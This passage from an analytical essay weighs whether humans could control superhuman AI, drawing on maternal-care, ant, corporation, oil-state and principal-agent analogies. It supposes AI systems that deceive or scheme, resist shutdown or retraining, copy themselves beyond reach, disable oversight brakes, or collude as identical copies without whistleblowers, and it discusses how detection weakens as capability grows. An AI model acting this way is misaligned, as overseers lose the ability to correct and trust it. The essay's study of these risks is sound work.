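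Optimists and pessimists also disagree about whether there will be any schemers. According to Cotra, optimists tend to think that advanced systems may have no long-term goals, and that the analogy treats these systems too much like people. Pessimists think that training will favour long-term goals because they are a simple way to do well at complicated tasks. They also expect only a couple of years between the first true schemers and systems powerful enough to decide humanity's future, which would leave little time to practise. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence that AIs will deceive people than that they have secret long-term plans.

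Cotra's story shows a difficulty in Hinton's proposal. A caring AI mother would be a saint, in Cotra's terms, and people would have to recognise one before handing over power. Until then, they would need the judgment that Hinton's five-year-old lacks. Hinton told Egan in August 2026 that people might manage to make AIs benevolent "because we're still in control". His plan is therefore to use the control people have now to produce an AI that will not need controlling later. If people misjudge its motives, they may be unable to correct the mistake after the handover.

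### Objections to "maternal instincts"

Hinton admits he does not know how to build such an instinct. He told Zhao (2025) that he had held the view for only a few months. His best reply is that evolution produced caring mothers, so developers might be able to do the same. But evolution had a very long time and could continue after failures in which the young died. Maternal care also differs between species. Mother rats are attracted to pups in general, while a ewe becomes attached to a particular lamb. A developer who wanted an AI that cared about everyone could end up with one that protected its owner at everyone else's expense.

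A very capable AI might also be able to remove the instinct. Hinton answers that most AI mothers would not want to, because they would not want people to die. This is a good argument, since an agent that cares about something has a reason not to make itself stop caring. But an AI whose instinct came out slightly wrong would want to keep it for the same reason.

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers do not have. Boran, who reports this criticism, adds that a machine can at best simulate caring, and that there is no guarantee that simulated care will last once incentives change. An illuminem article on maternal instincts describes how hormones and brain circuits turn adults who avoid infants into adults who cannot resist caring for them.

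The best reply is that people would need the AI to protect them reliably, whether or not it felt anything. That might be possible without oxytocin, just as aircraft fly without feathers. The worry about changing incentives is harder to answer, because it also applies to an AI without feelings. Developers would have to show that the AI still behaved caringly when doing so conflicted with its other goals and nobody was watching.

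Boran also calls the image sexist, though perhaps not intentionally, because it assumes that care is feminine and that self-sacrifice comes naturally to women. She adds that people question whether a maternal instinct exists in the form popular accounts describe. Hinton's argument would lose very little without the word "maternal", since it depends only on a strong party being devoted to a weak one, and fathers and adoptive parents care for children too.

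The suggestion that adults should live as infants is harder to remove. Hinton expects the leaders of technology companies to dislike his model because "we are the babies". Their dislike would be a fair objection to the outcome, since most adults want to make their own decisions as well as to be safe, but it would not show that he is wrong about what is safe.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objects on these grounds. She wants "human-centered AI that preserves human dignity and human agency", and says nobody should be asked to give up their dignity. Hinton's best reply is that this describes a good outcome but doesn't explain how people could secure it once AI is more capable than they are. Li speaks of AI as a tool, and if it remains one, people will not need it to love them. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, would prefer to build collaborative relationships between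 humans and AI. But collaborators usually need something from each other, and it is not obvious what a superintelligence would need from people.

LeCun thinks Hinton's idea is a simplified version of his own. As TechSpot reported in *Godfathers of AI*, he wants developers to hardwire AI systems so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. These would mainly be submission to humans and empathy, along with simpler rules such as not running people over. People would keep more control over such a system than over an AI mother, because a submissive system would let them stop it.

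But somebody still has to define submission and empathy in terms a machine can use. The essay *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes LeCun's suggestion that a system could be made empathetic by rewarding it when it perceives joy in nearby humans. Such a system might help people, but it might also drug them or seek out people who were already cheerful. LeCun's guardrails might also conflict. If a child refused a vaccination, a submissive nurse would stop, but an empathetic one might give it anyway.

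### Whether devotion would be enough

Suppose developers overcame all these problems and built an AI that was sincerely devoted to people. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks what this would be like for the weaker party. He imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, and describes the results in seven short memoirs by the humans. By "aligned" he means that the humans do what the ants would want, judged by the ants' own concepts, which may differ from what humans would consider good care.

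In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their colonies and spear anteaters. When the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans have no theory of disease and carry on helping the survivors. In the second, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near the colonies, so they breed anteaters on farms and release them next to the ants. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards. In the fifth, the humans study disease and identify a deadly fungus, but they may take only actions the ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but cannot use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

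The antifungal is like the child's vaccination. A mother can protect her child against a disease the child has never heard of because she does not need the child's agreement. If the weaker party has to understand and approve everything done for it, it will miss out on help it cannot understand. Without that requirement, it has to trust the stronger party.

Conitzer's last two memoirs give the humans more freedom. In one, they may do anything except alter the ants' way of life, so they fill other planets with laboratories devoted to the ants' safety while the ants stay on Earth, unaware that planets exist. Conitzer grants that some people might accept this arrangement. But the ants might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different ant hills, and the rule prevents that.

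In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It concludes that some ants should travel at close to the speed of light so they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand the choice would be different creatures. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them more than theirs.

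People may be closer to the five-year-old than to the ants. A child who screamed at the needle can read about the disease at twenty and agree with the decision. Similarly, people could ask an AI for its reasons and check some of them. Conitzer considers whether humans, with enough effort and help, could understand anything important that an AI understands, but sees no basis for confidence that they could. Conitzer mentions, as evidence of human limits, that people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century, but this evidence is weak, since physicists use the theory successfully anyway. Still, if some of an AI's decisions were beyond human understanding, people could not tell even afterwards whether those decisions had been good for them.

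## Corporations, states and hired experts: control through law, incentives and dependence

People control corporations through laws, competition, and the corporation's need for staff and customers, rather than relying on it to love them as a mother loves her baby. These controls seem to work even on organizations that can do far more than any individual. No engineer could design a modern airliner alone, but Boeing can, and governments still regulate it and passengers' families sue it. Voters dismiss governments, which are more powerful than any company. Managers direct scientists and lawyers who are cleverer than they are. The reassuring argument is that people already control things more capable than themselves, so they could control AI by similar means. The computer scientist Kuipers (2012), who thinks a robot takeover very unlikely, calls corporations artificial creatures that already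 act as intelligent agents in society, and sees the task as making them behave responsibly.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang draws the opposite conclusion from the same resemblance. He starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI told to pick strawberries that ends up covering the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technology companies already pursue growth in this way. Unlike a person, a corporation cannot notice that a goal has become absurd. Its executives can, but capitalism does not reward them for it, according to the passage in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022). Salon (2017) quotes Chiang as saying that the capitalists who fear superintelligence have created "a devil in their own image".

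Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that fusion power plants would resemble stars, yet nobody concludes that such plants will never exist. This answers Chiang's dismissal of the danger from AI, but not his complaint about corporations. The two problems are also connected, because a public that could not control AI developers would have little chance of controlling their models. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) observes that major models still flatter their users because developers choose to train them to please.

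The history of the tobacco industry partly supports Chiang's complaint. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose power to AI in small steps, mentions the decades in which the industry used its money to sway governments and public attitudes. The public eventually prevailed when American states sued and the largest cigarette makers agreed in 1998 to pay them more than $200 billion, but millions of smokers had died by then.

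A smoker could influence tobacco companies by not buying cigarettes, but only the state, through a legislature or a court, could overrule them. Regulating corporations is therefore mostly a case of one large organisation controlling another. Citizens facing their own government are a better test of whether the less capable can control the more capable.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace tests the argument for AI catastrophe by replacing "AI" with "corporation". In her version, corporations pursue goals, but nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals humanity has, and a company that only maximises revenue may end up harming society. Corporations are far more capable than individuals, so they will gather power until they control the future. Most people agree that corporations cause real problems but do not expect them to end humanity, so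 an argument that implies corporations will be catastrophic must be wrong somewhere or incomplete.

Grace expects critics to reply that corporations are made of people who can rein them in, or that corporations are not smart or coherent enough to take over. She answers that the argument about AI must then include these differences as premises, so that it applies to AI but not to corporations. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects to her choice of test, because the American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company. Governments also have a less reassuring record, since some have committed genocide and several keep nuclear weapons.

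### Whether corporations are superintelligent

AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* applies Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence to corporations. A speed superintelligence thinks as a human does but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds into a system that far outperforms any existing one. A quality superintelligence has thoughts that lesser minds would not reach however long they had.

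Of Bostrom's kinds of superintelligence, corporations come closest to the collective kind, though he reserves the term for systems far beyond any present organisation. A company can design a phone or run thousands of coffee shops because these jobs divide into pieces that individual people can do. But no company could write an operating system in a minute, however many programmers it hired, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity.

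Planning is harder to divide among many people. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010. The company would not play far above the level of its best player and would lose to the world champion. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a worldwide team on the internet. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are often worse strategists than their cleverest employee.

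Robert Miles, in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*, simulated a team in which everyone suggests an idea and the team keeps the best. Each person's ideas have an average quality of 100, with a standard deviation of 20. Miles reports that the best idea averages about 125 with a hundred people and 135 with a thousand. With that standard deviation, the averages should be about 150 and 165, but he is right that the gains shrink, since going from one person to a hundred adds about 50 points and going from a hundred to a thousand adds only about 15.

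Real teams do worse, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and the best idea helps only if somebody recognises it. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol partly with a move that a commentator took for a mistake. A company of Go players would probably have rejected that move if anyone had suggested it.

Companies are also slow. Miles compares them to a disk sent by post, which carries a lot of data but takes days to arrive. He thinks this is a large part of why governments can control them, since a government can sometimes react faster than a corporation. Software could do as much work as a corporation and also react faster than any person. The example of corporations therefore shows that people can control something that gets more done than they do, but it is much weaker evidence that they could control something able to plan better than they can.

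Strategy may matter less than this suggests. Grace argues that power also depends on money, allies and trust, and points out that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. If she is right, people could keep control of a cleverer party as long as they controlled what it needed.

### Members who can refuse or report

An organisation acts through its members, who have consciences and interests of their own. Yudkowsky notes that the people in even a tobacco company might balk if its plans required their own destruction. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Members can also leak an organisation's plans. A commenter on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, the forum version of Grace's essay, says that large corporations find it very hard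 to keep a massive conspiracy secret.

An organisation that replaced its staff with AI would lose people who could refuse its orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government cannot antagonise its police and army too much, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Replacing them with machines that obeyed every order would remove this restraint. Giving the machines the ability to refuse might restore it, but they might then also refuse a legitimate order, such as one to shut down.

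Large numbers would also give less protection if the agents were copies of one AI model. If ten thousand officers receive an outrageous order, some will disobey, but ten thousand copies might all obey or all refuse. For the same reason, a group of copies working against people might contain no whistleblower, unless developers had found a way to make AIs report one another.

### Workers, customers and taxpayers

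Companies also depend on people who never think of resisting them. A café needs baristas, and customers with wages to spend. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 per cent of the American economy and labour's share of the economy at around 60 per cent. Workers and customers exploit this dependence deliberately when they strike or boycott, but most of its effect is unplanned, because a business has to offer something people want to get their money. States need taxes, soldiers and a population that mostly obeys the law without force. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped push states to educate their people and give them political rights.

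They think this dependence may do more than elections to keep institutions serving people, and that AI would weaken it. Workers whom a company can easily replace gain little by striking. People without wages have less to spend, so companies have less reason to please them. Governments would tax the profits of AI instead of people's earnings, and so would depend less on their citizens. A government could pay everyone an income, but that would make its citizens more dependent on it.

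None of this requires an AI to want power. In *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), Alexander imagines an extreme version of this process, in which corporations automate their workers and then their management until they can trade and grow without any people.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out conflict. They include the feedback that makes matters worse but not the feedback that would slow the process, so society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Kulveit and colleagues consider opposition, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Jedlička's criticism is still fair if their scenario is meant as a forecast, since people who lose their livelihoods often organise. But strikes work because employers depend on workers. Automation would remove that dependence,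 so opposition that relied on strikes would have to succeed while employers still needed workers.

Grace points out that AIs will probably not receive wages, and that it will be harder for them to accumulate power if the proceeds of their work go to their owners. Most people could then lose control of companies and governments to a small group of human owners who still control the AIs.

People have a similar hold over AI today, because data centres need people to build, power and repair them. That hold would last only until machines could do that work.

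### Evidence from oil states

Some governments already need their citizens less than most governments do. In what political scientists call rentier states, the government gets much of its income from foreign sources, such as oil buyers, instead of from its own people's work. If depending on citizens keeps governments responsive to them, rentier states should be less democratic than other states.

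Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state from 0 (a perfect autocracy) to 10 (a full democracy) and asked whether its reliance on oil exports predicted its score five years later. He allowed for other influences, including national income, religion and the state's earlier score. In a state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were worth about 45 per cent of national output, oil lowered the score by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and the export money mostly goes to private sellers.

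Ross also found that states were more democratic when they raised more of their revenue from taxes on things like incomes, profits and sales. Allowing for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent, so the taxes could explain only part of that effect.

The study's main weakness is that oil states may differ from other states in ways unrelated to oil. A stricter method, fixed effects, removes lasting differences between countries by looking at changes within each one. When Ross tried it, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

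Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, applied this stricter method to data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. They also followed 53 states that relied on resources and concluded that 45 had benefited or been unaffected, while eight might have suffered.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Few countries produced much oil before the 1940s, and foreign companies took most of the profits in developing countries until governments seized control of them in the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil did so at more than twice the rate of countries with it, and the effect of oil remained under the stricter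 method. Andersen and Ross also criticise the count of 53 states for not comparing them with states without oil, which had made much more progress towards democracy.

The effect appeared once the money went to governments, which supports the idea that dependence matters. But O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect using several measures of democracy, so the question is not settled.

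Even if Andersen and Ross are right, their result concerns autocracies staying autocratic, not democracies collapsing. Norway became a major oil producer and remained democratic, and a democracy that grew rich from AI might do the same. But oil can replace only the money a state gets from its citizens. Norway still needs Norwegians as police officers, soldiers and officials, and AI could replace that work as well.

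### Rivals and courts

Corporations also restrain one another. Yudkowsky emphasises that each one faces similar-sized companies, stronger governments and trading partners it cannot do without. Several AIs of similar ability might keep one another in check in the same way, provided they did not cooperate against people. Yudkowsky worries that one could become far more capable than the others. If an AI could rapidly improve itself, a two-month lead over its nearest rival might become overwhelming.

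Competition can also weaken human control. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose business to companies that let AI decide, and states to face the same pressure from other states. Companies might all hand more decisions to machines even if none of them could dominate the rest.

Courts control a corporation partly by threatening the people who run it. In Yudkowsky's example, a company might profit from having a rival's chief executive murdered, but the people who arranged the killing would risk prison and receive only some of the benefit.

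A court cannot imprison an AI, and a fine would fall on its owner. Fines could work well as long as the owner can restrain the AI, just as fining dog owners encourages them to use a lead, but they would do little about an AI that its owner could not stop. Courts also need people who can understand and use the law, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that laws drafted and interpreted by AI might become too complex for people to do so.

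### Hired experts and the cost of cheating

A manager with cleverer staff faces what economists call a principal–agent problem. The principal delegates a task to an agent, who often knows more about it and may want something different. Cotra's child heir faces an extreme version of this problem, and most adults face a milder one when they hire a lawyer or a builder.

Suppose a homeowner hires an electrician, who could save £10 by using poor cable behind a wall. If an inspector catches this, the electrician loses money in fines and future work. In general, if an agent gains g by cheating and has a probability p of being caught and losing F, the average profit from cheating is g − pF. Cheating brings no average profit when pF is at least g. A penalty of £20 is enough to deter the electrician if the inspector catches half of all cheats, but it has to be £1,000 if the inspector catches only one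 in a hundred.

This works even if the homeowner does not understand wiring, because the inspector does. But no penalty can exceed what the agent has to lose. If the electrician had only £500 to lose, the inspector would have to catch at least one cheat in fifty.

A very capable AI might be harder to catch, which would lower p, and might have more to gain, which would raise g. The penalty, F, is also unclear. Developers could shut the system down or retrain it, but this would deter it only if it cared about staying as it was. And if cheating let it take permanent control, nobody could impose the penalty.

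The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that research on principals and agents does not support the fear that the problem of controlling agents becomes catastrophic as they get smarter. Agents gain from knowing more than their principals, but in the usual models this gain is limited and does not generally grow with the agents' intelligence.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) that the research does not rule out the fear either. Economists have rarely modelled a principal who is much less capable than the agent and unaware of some of what it could do. Their models also usually assume that the principal can enforce the contract. This is a strong reply to Hanson, because the dispute is about whether people could enforce anything against a superintelligence.

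Experiments give some reason to expect that detection will get harder. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) that weaker AI models generally became less successful at overseeing stronger ones as the gap in ability widened.

Companies detect and punish misconduct, but they also limit what employees can do, for example by restricting access to accounts or requiring a second signature on large payments. They could restrict an AI model in the same way, and give someone the means to stop it during a task.

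This would work like the driving instructor's brake pedal. The person in charge could be less capable than the model, but would have to notice a problem in time, and the model would have to be unable or unwilling to disable the brake. A model that copied itself onto computers outside the company might also be beyond the reach of the police, whereas an employee who gets past a company's restrictions still has to live somewhere the police can reach.
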